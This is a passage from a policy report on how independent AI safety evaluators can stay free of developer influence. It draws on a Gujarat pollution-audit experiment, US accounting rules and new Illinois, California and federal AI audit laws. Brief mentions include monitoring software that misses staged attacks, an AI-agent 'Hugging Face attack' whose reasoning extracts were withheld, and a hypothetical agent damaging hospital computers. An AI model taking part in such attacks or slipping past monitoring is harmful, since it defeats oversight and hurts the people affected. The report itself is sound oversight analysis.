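Donors' investments are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman objects that under AEF-1 an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He compares this to oil company investors funding a charity that then pays for "independent" assessments of BP and Shell. The quoted part of METR's reasonable-person test does not address donors' stakes, because it concerns conflicts of interest among the staff working on an assessment.

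Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $5 million a year and owns $10 billion of a developer's shares. A harsh report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the donor $100 million, 20 times the annual grant. Even without a threat from the donor, knowing where the money came from and worrying about the next grant would be enough to influence the evaluator's staff.

The figures are invented, but safety funding is connected to share prices. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant and that Coefficient Giving is a funder. Stan also reports that the next $40 billion a year of funding depends on two stock market listings.

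This does not show that any donor has influenced a report. People who pay for safety research may be more willing than other investors to lose money over a damaging finding, and an evaluator with many donors can risk upsetting one. Still, the scope of METR's published rule is strange. It bars an engineer at a frontier AI company from giving METR $1,000 but does not mention donations from an outside investor with $1 billion in the same company.

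An evaluator could ask its largest donors whether they hold substantial stakes in any developer it assesses, and publish a yes or no for each. It would not need to reveal the value of their investments. Readers would then at least know about the connection from the start, unlike Epoch's mathematicians, who did not initially know about its connection to OpenAI.

### Future access as leverage

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address the influence of future access. METR's admissions in the Frontier Risk Report support his point about the incentive, but no set of rules for evaluators could remove it, because the developer decides whom to invite. Evaluators can promise to disclose their hopes for future work, but only the company can promise not to punish them for a bad report. The Forum's letter asks companies for protection against retaliation over unflattering findings, including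 retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after such findings. It does not specifically ask companies to guarantee another evaluation.

Some evidence suggests that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access.

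Anthropic did not drop METR after the harsh review, which counts against the idea that an evaluator has to choose between criticism and access. But Anthropic may be more tolerant of criticism than other companies, or may have thought that dropping METR would look worse than the review did. Readers also cannot tell from one harsh review how many milder criticisms METR has left out of other reports.

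### A job offer halfway through an assessment

The gap Bak-Coleman describes on pending job offers has already come up. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate because talks are not employment. METR did tell readers about the talks in its own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source.

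A firm job offer would be a harder test of these rules. Suppose a researcher, Dana, is four weeks into an eight-week assessment of a developer's monitoring software and has drafted a finding that it misses too many attacks. The developer then offers her a job at twice her salary, plus shares.

At METR, someone would have to write down the offer and Dana's part in the work, then ask whether an outsider would trust the assessment less. An outsider almost certainly would, since she could soon own shares in the company she was criticising. METR would reduce the conflict if it could, perhaps by giving her work to a colleague, and disclose whatever remained. Its policy allows some judgement about how far to go. The November case suggests that METR does not always exclude people in job talks from an assessment.

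At Apollo, the result would depend on whether Apollo counts an offer as a financial interest. Dana owns no shares yet but could get them by accepting it. If Apollo counted the offer, she would have to leave the evaluation immediately, which is a clearer result than at METR. But Apollo's published rules would not require the organization to tell readers why she left or which findings she had worked on.

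Under AEF-1, Dana could truthfully answer no to the question about working for the developer as long as she started the new job after the evaluation finished, even if only a day later. The general rule should still lead the evaluator to disclose the offer, which is plainly a potential conflict, but an evaluator that treated the checklist as the whole standard might not disclose it.

All three sets of rules would struggle to cover Dana's situation before the offer arrived. If she only hoped to work for the developer one day, she might soften her criticism, but she would have no event to report. Higher pay at evaluators would help a little, and in *Careers*, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. But a nonprofit has no shares to offer, and a developer's shares could be worth far more than the difference in salary.

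The engagement terms could bar the developer from recruiting anyone on the assessment until some months after publication. This cooling-off period would bind the developer, which has the money, but it would also deny Dana a job opportunity. Because the field has few employers, a period of several years would be hard to justify. A short period would not stop a developer from rewarding her later, but she would write her report before receiving any offer.

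If an offer came anyway, Dana should tell her employer the same day and stop working on the findings. A colleague could then repeat her most important tests from the records. The report could give the dates when the job talks began, when she received the offer and when she stopped work, and list the findings she had drafted by then. Readers could see whether she criticized the monitoring software before the offer, and whether anyone softened that criticism afterwards.

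## What happens when a company stops choosing and paying its auditor

Evaluators can turn down gifts and disclose friendships, but their own rules cannot stop a developer from hiring someone more lenient next time. To prevent that, someone other than the developer has to choose the evaluator and control their pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this idea on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

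### How factories bought clean reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the factory's air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

On paper, the system had serious safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

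Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### What the researchers changed

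The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the average cost and left a small profit.
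- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

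Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in both groups.

### More honest reports and less pollution

Auditors under the old system made plants look cleaner than they were. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the backchecks, were between 75% and 100% of the limit, which was low enough for the plant to pass but not so low that it looked suspicious.

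Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned and paid it. This suggests the fall does not just reflect more honest firms joining the new system.

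Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system made the difference look larger, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%, but the article reports it in standard deviations.

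The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly far above it. The regulator's habits probably explain why those plants acted. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports were therefore riskiest for the worst polluters. If the regulator had ignored the reports, the auditors might have become more truthful without reducing pollution.

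### Which part of the package worked

The experiment's results can be attributed to the package as a whole, but not to any single part of it. Every plant in the new system got random auditor assignment, central payment and backchecks together, and the sample was too small to test them separately.

The evidence about two of the parts, pay for accuracy and backchecks, is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began in the second year. This suggests that the bonus made them more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been backchecked at a plant under the old system also reported more accurately at other such plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

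Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or pass some of the money back to the plant. Without random assignment, an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants could choose whom to hire next. And an auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of the measurements would be tempted to skip some of them.

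The researchers tentatively put the better system's extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300.

Gujarat made random assignment mandatory statewide in 2015. J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed cost and that software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence the choice. J-PAL's summary doesn't include results for the statewide system, so it is unclear whether auditors stayed honest after the researchers stopped running it.

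India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules under which environmental auditors are also supposed to be assigned at random. But the rules list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project, among an auditor's jobs, and leave fees to later guidelines. If companies can still pick auditors for some of this work, those auditors will have a reason to please them. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

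### How US law treats company accountants

The United States took a different approach after Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. The following year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still paid their auditors under the act, but it changed who inside the company oversaw them.

According to PolicyRisk, the law requires a committee of independent board members to pick the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The finance chief, whose figures the auditor examines, is therefore not supposed to control the auditor's contract. The auditor also cannot sell the company certain other services. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Audit Requirements* lists bookkeeping and designing the company's financial systems as examples. An auditor that had designed the accounting system would have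 to criticise its own work whenever the system failed.

In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, set out the detailed rules in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. The partners who lead an audit must be replaced after five or seven years, depending on their role. The company's audit committee must approve every service the auditor provides, and the company must tell investors what it paid for those services. Audit partners cannot earn money for selling non-audit services to the client.

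The SEC also imposed a cooling-off period. A firm cannot audit a client if a member of its audit team took certain senior jobs there, such as chief financial officer, less than a year before the audit begins. This gives the firm a reason to care where its staff go. But the rule covers only senior posts, so an equivalent rule for AI evaluators would also have to cover ordinary technical jobs to stop a developer from hiring a researcher like Dana in the middle of an assessment.

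The duty to discuss independence in writing comes from Rule 3526 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audit firms. Under PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*, an audit firm must do the following before it takes on a client, and again every year:

- describe to the audit committee, in writing, all relationships that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence"
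- discuss with the committee how these could affect the firm's independence
- keep a record of the substance of that discussion

Each year the firm must also confirm in writing that it is independent. If a client's new finance chief used to be a partner at the audit firm, the firm would have to tell the client's audit committee, even if the partner left long enough ago to satisfy the cooling-off rule. It would also have to discuss with the committee whether its staff might hesitate to challenge a former boss, and keep a written record of the discussion. The committee could then ask for different staff or choose another firm.

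### Whether the accounting rules improved audits

It is harder to tell whether these rules worked than it was in Gujarat. Congress changed the law for most listed companies at about the same time, so there was no randomly chosen group of companies still under the old rules. Congress also created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms, and those inspections could explain any improvement. A second team also can't check a company's profits as easily as it can repeat a pollution reading, because profits depend on estimates, such as how many customers will pay their debts.

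Some indirect evidence supports limiting an auditor's financial ties to its client. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that the hope of future income can affect expert judgement, but it does not show that the Sarbanes-Oxley rules removed the problem for accountants.

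The record of breaches is less encouraging. Joe Mont of Compliance Week reported in 2019 that audit firms were still finding new ways to break the independence rules, partly because non-audit services were so profitable. Some breaches may have been harmless, though. Goodwin's *SEC Updates Auditor Independence Rule* (2020) reports that the SEC relaxed some requirements because they had led to insubstantial technical violations and taken up audit committees' time. In one of the SEC's examples, the problem was an audit partner's outstanding student loans from college.

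Breaches are therefore a poor measure of audit quality. A firm can break a rule over a student loan and still audit the accounts well, or follow every rule and miss a fraud. Reported breaches might also rise because firms have started to look for them.

In the U.S. Code, Congress ordered a study of whether companies should also have to change audit firms regularly, a more drastic step, but did not require it. When a partner steps down after five years, a colleague at the same firm takes over, and the firm still wants to keep the client.

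### A common fund for AI evaluations

AI companies could copy central payment more easily than any other part of the Gujarat system, and Anthropic has said it favours pooled or government funding in the long term. Suppose five developers each paid $8 million a year into a fund, which paid evaluators a fixed $4 million for each of ten assessments. A harsh evaluator would earn as much as a lenient one. The fee would have to cover the full cost of the work, as the flat fee in Gujarat did, or evaluators would be tempted to cut their testing short.

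The fund would need protection from its contributors. If payments were voluntary, a developer could threaten to withdraw its fifth of the money after an unfavorable report. If the five developers ran the fund, evaluators might have to please all of them instead of one. A US court can order the parties to pay an expert's fee whatever the expert's report concludes, and the fund would need similar authority to make developers pay.

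A fund would also do little for METR, which already refuses payment from AI companies. It still depends on them for access, and pooled money would not change that. Taking away developers' choice of evaluator would matter much more for METR.

If developers keep choosing their evaluators, a smaller step based on the accounting rules would be to have a board committee, instead of the managers whose work is under review, hire the evaluator and settle its terms. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could do this. Evaluators could also adopt the written discussion that Rule 3526 requires, but they should publish most of it, because a board committee represents the company and not the people its models might harm.

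Some current arrangements would be questionable under the accounting rules. The PCAOB treats an auditor reviewing its own work as a threat to independence, which would be a problem for Goodfire at OpenAI. It also disqualifies an auditor that receives a commission from its client. If Anthropic paid Accenture a commission for each customer it found, an accounting firm in Accenture's position could not audit Anthropic.

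### Checking an evaluator's findings

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because two people who measured the same chimney with the same equipment should have got similar results. Parts of an AI evaluation can be checked in the same way. If an evaluator reports that a company's monitoring software missed 10 of 100 staged attacks, a second team could replay a random 20 of the 100 attacks. The company would have to keep the same versions of the model and the software, because repeating the test on a changed system would do little to verify the first result.

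Other findings, such as METR's rough estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, depend on judgement. A somewhat different figure from a second evaluator would not prove that METR had lied, but the second evaluator could still check whether METR had copied the data correctly, left out inconvenient interviews or miscalculated.

Bonuses for accuracy would be risky for the same reason. In Gujarat, the backcheck showed roughly what the right answer was. If a fund paid AI evaluators for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to guess that team's conclusions, and an evaluator who noticed something everyone else had missed could lose money by reporting it. Bonuses would make more sense for tests that a second team can repeat exactly.

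Suitable checkers would also be hard to find. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were never allowed to audit the kind of plant in the experiment, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. A rival organisation or former colleagues would probably check an AI evaluator's work, and few others would have the skills to do it or permission to see the evidence. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues worried that checkers and auditors might collude over a longer period.

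### Drawing lots among a few evaluators

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in the second, and they offered to do more audits under the new system than there were plants. The AI industry has far fewer evaluators, and they are not interchangeable. It would be a poor choice to have SecureBio, whose expertise is in biology, inspect a training run, or to have Goodfire test whether a model could help someone make a virus.

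Suppose six evaluators can test monitoring software. Two employ people who recently worked for the developer, one sells the developer a product, and another is too busy. Choosing randomly between the remaining two would still be worthwhile, because the developer could not reward the more lenient one with the job. But if only one is left, a random draw is pointless, and the developer and the evaluator both know they will deal with each other again next year. An outside body could then allow an evaluator with a minor conflict of interest and disclose the conflict, or pay to train more evaluators.

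A new evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. An AI evaluator could serve one non-renewable term of, say, three years. It would have time to understand the systems and no reason to be lenient in the hope of another term, but its staff would also have time to make friends at the company.

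Developers could reasonably object that each new evaluator gives another group of people access to their secrets. They could ask the assigning body to vet evaluators before the draw, and reject one afterwards only for a specific security reason that the body accepts. An unlimited right to refuse would let a developer keep rejecting evaluators until it got the one it wanted.

Someone would also have to compel the developer to give evaluators access. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet in each year of the experiment about 30% of the plants in the new system did not submit one. Some were exempt or had shut down, and others took the risk.

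## Laws on AI auditors and on staff who speak to them

Gujarat's regulator could punish a factory that did not submit an audit. Illinois has become the first US state to require independent safety audits of AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a large developer that fails to arrange its yearly audit could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

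California has also passed laws on AI auditors, and members of Congress have proposed a federal system. None of these measures requires auditors and developers to log their private conversations. The main whistleblower rules for AI companies also do not include evaluators among the people to whom staff can safely report a danger.

### Which rules are in force

The table gives the position in late 2026. A "frontier" developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

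| Measure | Status | Who must hire an outside evaluator | Record of contact with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; takes effect January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | None required |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register from 2029 | Nobody | No log, but auditors keep the evidence for their results for 10 years |
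| California SB 813 | Law; state criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | None required |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | The biggest frontier developers | No log, but some written exchanges after each report |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign it, with exceptions | No log, but companies describe the access they gave |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nobody | No known requirement |

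The accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these. CNBC reports that the one-page document encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and that President Trump called it "morally binding". The passages CNBC quotes do not cover what companies and evaluators may discuss or what they should record.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, requires the auditor to check whether the company has complied with the act. Compliance includes following the company's own published safety framework.

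The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. A developer could not hire an evaluator in which it owns shares, but the auditor could still want to be hired again the next year. The text doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a business relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic.

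The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The text does not mention interviews with staff, so an auditor who wanted to ask an engineer why a test ended early might have to rely on the company's goodwill. The company can also require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets but could leave the auditor with no written record of what an engineer said.

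The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, so readers would know that something was missing. METR and Redwood could not promise readers they would know this in their summer pilot at OpenAI. The Illinois auditor has no express right to publish the report or dispute a redaction.

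The report must list the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. It does not have to mention comments on drafts. If a manager persuaded the auditor to call a serious fault "minor" before the report was final, readers would see only "minor", with no redaction to warn them.

### California's register of auditors

CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two bills on the same day in September. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Anthropic had backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them.

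The first law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), covers audits of the internal controls and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits. It is unclear whether a voluntary risk assessment by METR would count as such an audit, since it might examine the same controls for a different purpose.

Registered auditors must follow several rules on conflicts of interest:

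- They cannot take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They cannot audit their own work.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.

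The last two rules cover gaps in the AEF-1 checklist. Dana, the researcher with a job offer from the developer she was assessing, could not discuss the offer until she had left the audit, but she could accept it the day after she left. Legislators considered making auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company, but dropped the idea.

The auditor sends its report to the company, and nobody has to publish it. The report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access. Legislators dropped a clause on confidential information, which leaves confidentiality mostly to contracts and other laws. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's standards.

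California's second law creates a category of expert auditor called the "independent verification organisation". According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for these organisations by 2028. They may charge market rates but not fees that depend on their findings. The agency must also consider whether an applicant has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Embedded evaluators may struggle to meet this test, as they would Anthropic's similar standard.

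Each organisation must report yearly on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding. The law gives it no right of access to developers and has no rule on publishing individual assessments.

### The federal proposal

Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026. The policy nonprofit Fathom, which had proposed licensed verification organisations a year earlier, helped draft the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee.

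The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, for frontier developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

The developer would choose its own verifier, but the verifier would have a reason not to be too lenient, because the government would have to revoke its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had failed to carry out.

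Verifiers would also have better access than Illinois auditors. The developer would have to provide "personnel" as well as documents and systems, so a verifier could ask for interviews. Confidentiality rules would have to be narrow, and the verifier's report would have to describe any significant limit on its access.

Under the bill, the verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. So the developer could not receive the final report early and press for changes before officials saw it. But the bill does not prohibit the verifier from showing the developer a draft.

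After each report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier in writing how it planned to fix any problems. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes were adequate, and the developer would have to pass that opinion to the government. Of the texts in the table, this one comes closest to requiring a record of contact, but the record would begin only after the verifier had reached its conclusions.

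Under the bill, the developer would publish a redacted report within 30 days. Federal and state law officers could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction that seemed too broad. The bill does not give this right to the public or to the verifier, who would know best what was missing.

If Congress passed the bill, states could no longer enforce laws that impose new duties on developers regarding third-party audits. Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement. California's register might survive, because it mainly regulates auditors.

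### The European code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. Companies can skip this if a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they cannot find suitable evaluators after searching for them.

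Under the code, a company passes any available outside reports to the European AI Office, subject to confidentiality duties, and the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. When evaluators test a model that is already on the market, the company should not retaliate over what they publish, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Companies also tell the AI Office what access and resources they gave outside evaluators. This would show whether an evaluator had only four days with a model, but not what the evaluator and the company said to each other during that time.

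### What the record-keeping rules would miss

California's auditors must keep the documents needed to show the basis of their results, and federal verifiers would have to keep the materials supporting their reports. Neither requirement covers attempts to influence the auditor or verifier.

Suppose an engineer emails an auditor to explain why the company left three of 50 tests out of its figures. If the auditor relies on this explanation, the auditor has to keep the email as part of the basis for the result. A manager then phones to say that a harsh report would make it hard to work together again. Neither rule requires anyone to record this call, because it is not evidence about the model.

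Legislators could close this gap by requiring a list of the company's requests to change findings, with the auditor's response to each. The list would add little paperwork because it would leave out routine questions. A manager could still apply pressure by hinting, and the auditor would have to decide whether a hint counted as a request.

### To whom an employee may report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has protected some AI company staff since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee", meaning one whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, for reporting certain dangers or violations of the act. The employee may report to:

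- the state's Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem

Independent evaluators are not on the list. Illinois's law closely tracks SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list, but not evaluators. Based on this list alone, the dismissed OpenAI researchers' messages to Greenblatt would not have been protected reports, whatever they contained.

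California's AB 1405 bars an auditor from punishing its own staff for reporting its violations to the state. Anyone else, including an employee of the company under audit, can report a registered auditor's misconduct through a state website, but the law does not stop the company from punishing that employee for doing so.

Existing federal law gives limited protection to staff who speak to evaluators. A person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under trade secrets law. Evaluators are usually neither officials nor lawyers, so this immunity does not usually cover disclosures to them. In 2025 senators proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports to regulators, Congress and the employer's own managers.

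The House sponsors' earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) also lists whistleblower protections among the draft's main features. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as part of the same broader framework, but that Act has no such section. It would give verifiers a right to talk to staff but would not protect staff who speak to them.

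### An engineer who tells an evaluator about a hidden failure

Suppose Maya tests monitoring software at a large developer in California. The software misses 30 of 100 staged attacks, but her manager records only three misses, and the company publicly claims that its monitoring catches nearly all such attacks. Maya tells an embedded evaluator about this over lunch.

Maya's job probably makes her a covered employee. Her information probably qualifies too, because SB 53 bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the evaluator is not a protected recipient. He has a desk and a security pass, but he is not an employee of the company, so he does not count as a colleague with authority to investigate. If the company dismissed Maya for speaking to him, SB 53 would not clearly protect her.

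She would have been safer taking the same facts to the Attorney General. Suppose she reports them there the next day, and the company dismisses her a week later. Under SB 53 she would have to show that her report to the state contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason, and it might claim that she had breached confidentiality at lunch.

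This excuse would be hard for Anthropic to use, because the company encourages its staff to share information with METR. The excuse would be more plausible at a company where staff need approval for each subject they discuss with an evaluator.

California's general whistleblower law might also help Maya. It covers employees who are punished because their employer believes they may go to a government agency. She could argue that the company dismissed her because it expected the evaluator to refer her to a state agency. She would need evidence of what her managers were thinking, though, and they are unlikely to have written it down.

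Legislators could solve much of this by adding independent evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Developers could fairly object that a rival might set up an "evaluator" to collect their secrets. The protection could therefore cover only evaluators that the developer had already let in or a government had licensed, and that had agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. Until then, an evaluator should warn staff before an interview that the law may not protect them, and tell them how to reach the Attorney General.

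### When a court could order evaluators to produce messages

A court can order an evaluator or a developer to hand over their messages even if the engagement terms include a confidentiality clause. In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand documents that are relevant to a claim or defence, if the request is proportionate to the case, and can subpoena people outside the case, such as an evaluator. If whoever receives the demand or subpoena objects, a judge decides, and can limit who sees the documents.

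If a developer uses an evaluation to defend itself in a lawsuit, its messages with the evaluator become more relevant. Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, the hospital sues, and the developer replies that an independent evaluator found its monitoring adequate. The hospital could then ask for the drafts and the developer's comments to find out whether the evaluation was originally harsher. In California, SB 813 makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so both sides would have reason to argue about how the auditor reached its findings.

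*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviewed lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. To avoid handing over evidence, companies often argued that it was a trade secret, that producing it would be too much work, or that it would violate users' privacy. They also claimed that the other side did not need it because published descriptions or studies were enough.

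Courts have disagreed about that last argument in cases over TrueAllele, software that analyses DNA evidence. In 2015 a California court refused a defendant access to its source code, partly because published studies already supported the software. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the software's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings over TrueAllele's code that Cen and colleagues counted.

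An AI developer could similarly argue that an evaluator's published report makes the private messages between them unnecessary. But the New Jersey court's reasoning suggests that the report is weak evidence of the evaluator's independence, because the developer may have influenced it.

The hospital would also face what Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22", because it has to explain why it needs the messages but may be unable to do so without having read them. A contact log would help, because the hospital could ask for the comments that the developer sent on a particular date. Developers may dislike logs for this reason.

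Courts also give more protection to people outside a case than to the parties. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and could reasonably object to searching three years of messages for someone else's lawsuit. Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. For example, a judge might let the hospital's expert read a few drafts at the evaluator's office instead of ordering the evaluator to copy everything.

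Some of the new measures would keep auditors' papers from the public without clearly keeping them out of court. In Illinois, journalists will not be able to use the state's freedom of information law to get auditors' notes that the state holds. The FRONTIER Act would do the same for verifiers' material held by the federal government. The act would also limit lawsuits against verifiers. Someone suing a verifier for wilful misconduct over a death or serious injury could not demand its documents until the verifier had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

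A court order could expose employees who spoke to an evaluator in confidence. An evaluator can promise not to volunteer a source's name, but it should not promise to keep the name secret under all circumstances, because it cannot count on the legal protection that many states give journalists' sources. A judge might agree to hide names, especially if the case did not depend on who had spoken, but the employee would have to speak before anyone could predict that decision.

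Deleting messages to keep them out of a lawsuit is risky. Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence. A federal court can impose severe penalties on a party that deliberately destroyed messages to keep them from the other side. A disappearing-messages setting that is normally sensible can therefore cause serious trouble if it stays on after an accident.

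### California's suit against OpenAI

California's November 2026 suit could test some of these rules. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety, according to ITPro. ITPro's report does not mention any request for messages between OpenAI and its evaluators, which is unsurprising this early because the two sides usually demand documents from each other only after a suit has begun.

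The state would have good reason to ask. Bonta's examples include the Hugging Face attack, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for METR. They disclosed in their public report when they sent drafts to OpenAI and that OpenAI had held back many extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the state could ask specifically for the private report, the missing extracts and OpenAI's comments on the drafts.

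OpenAI could object that these contain trade secrets, but a judge could let the state's lawyers read them without making them public. The dismissed researchers' disappearing Signal messages to Greenblatt would be harder to obtain, and the state would have to explain how they relate to its claims.
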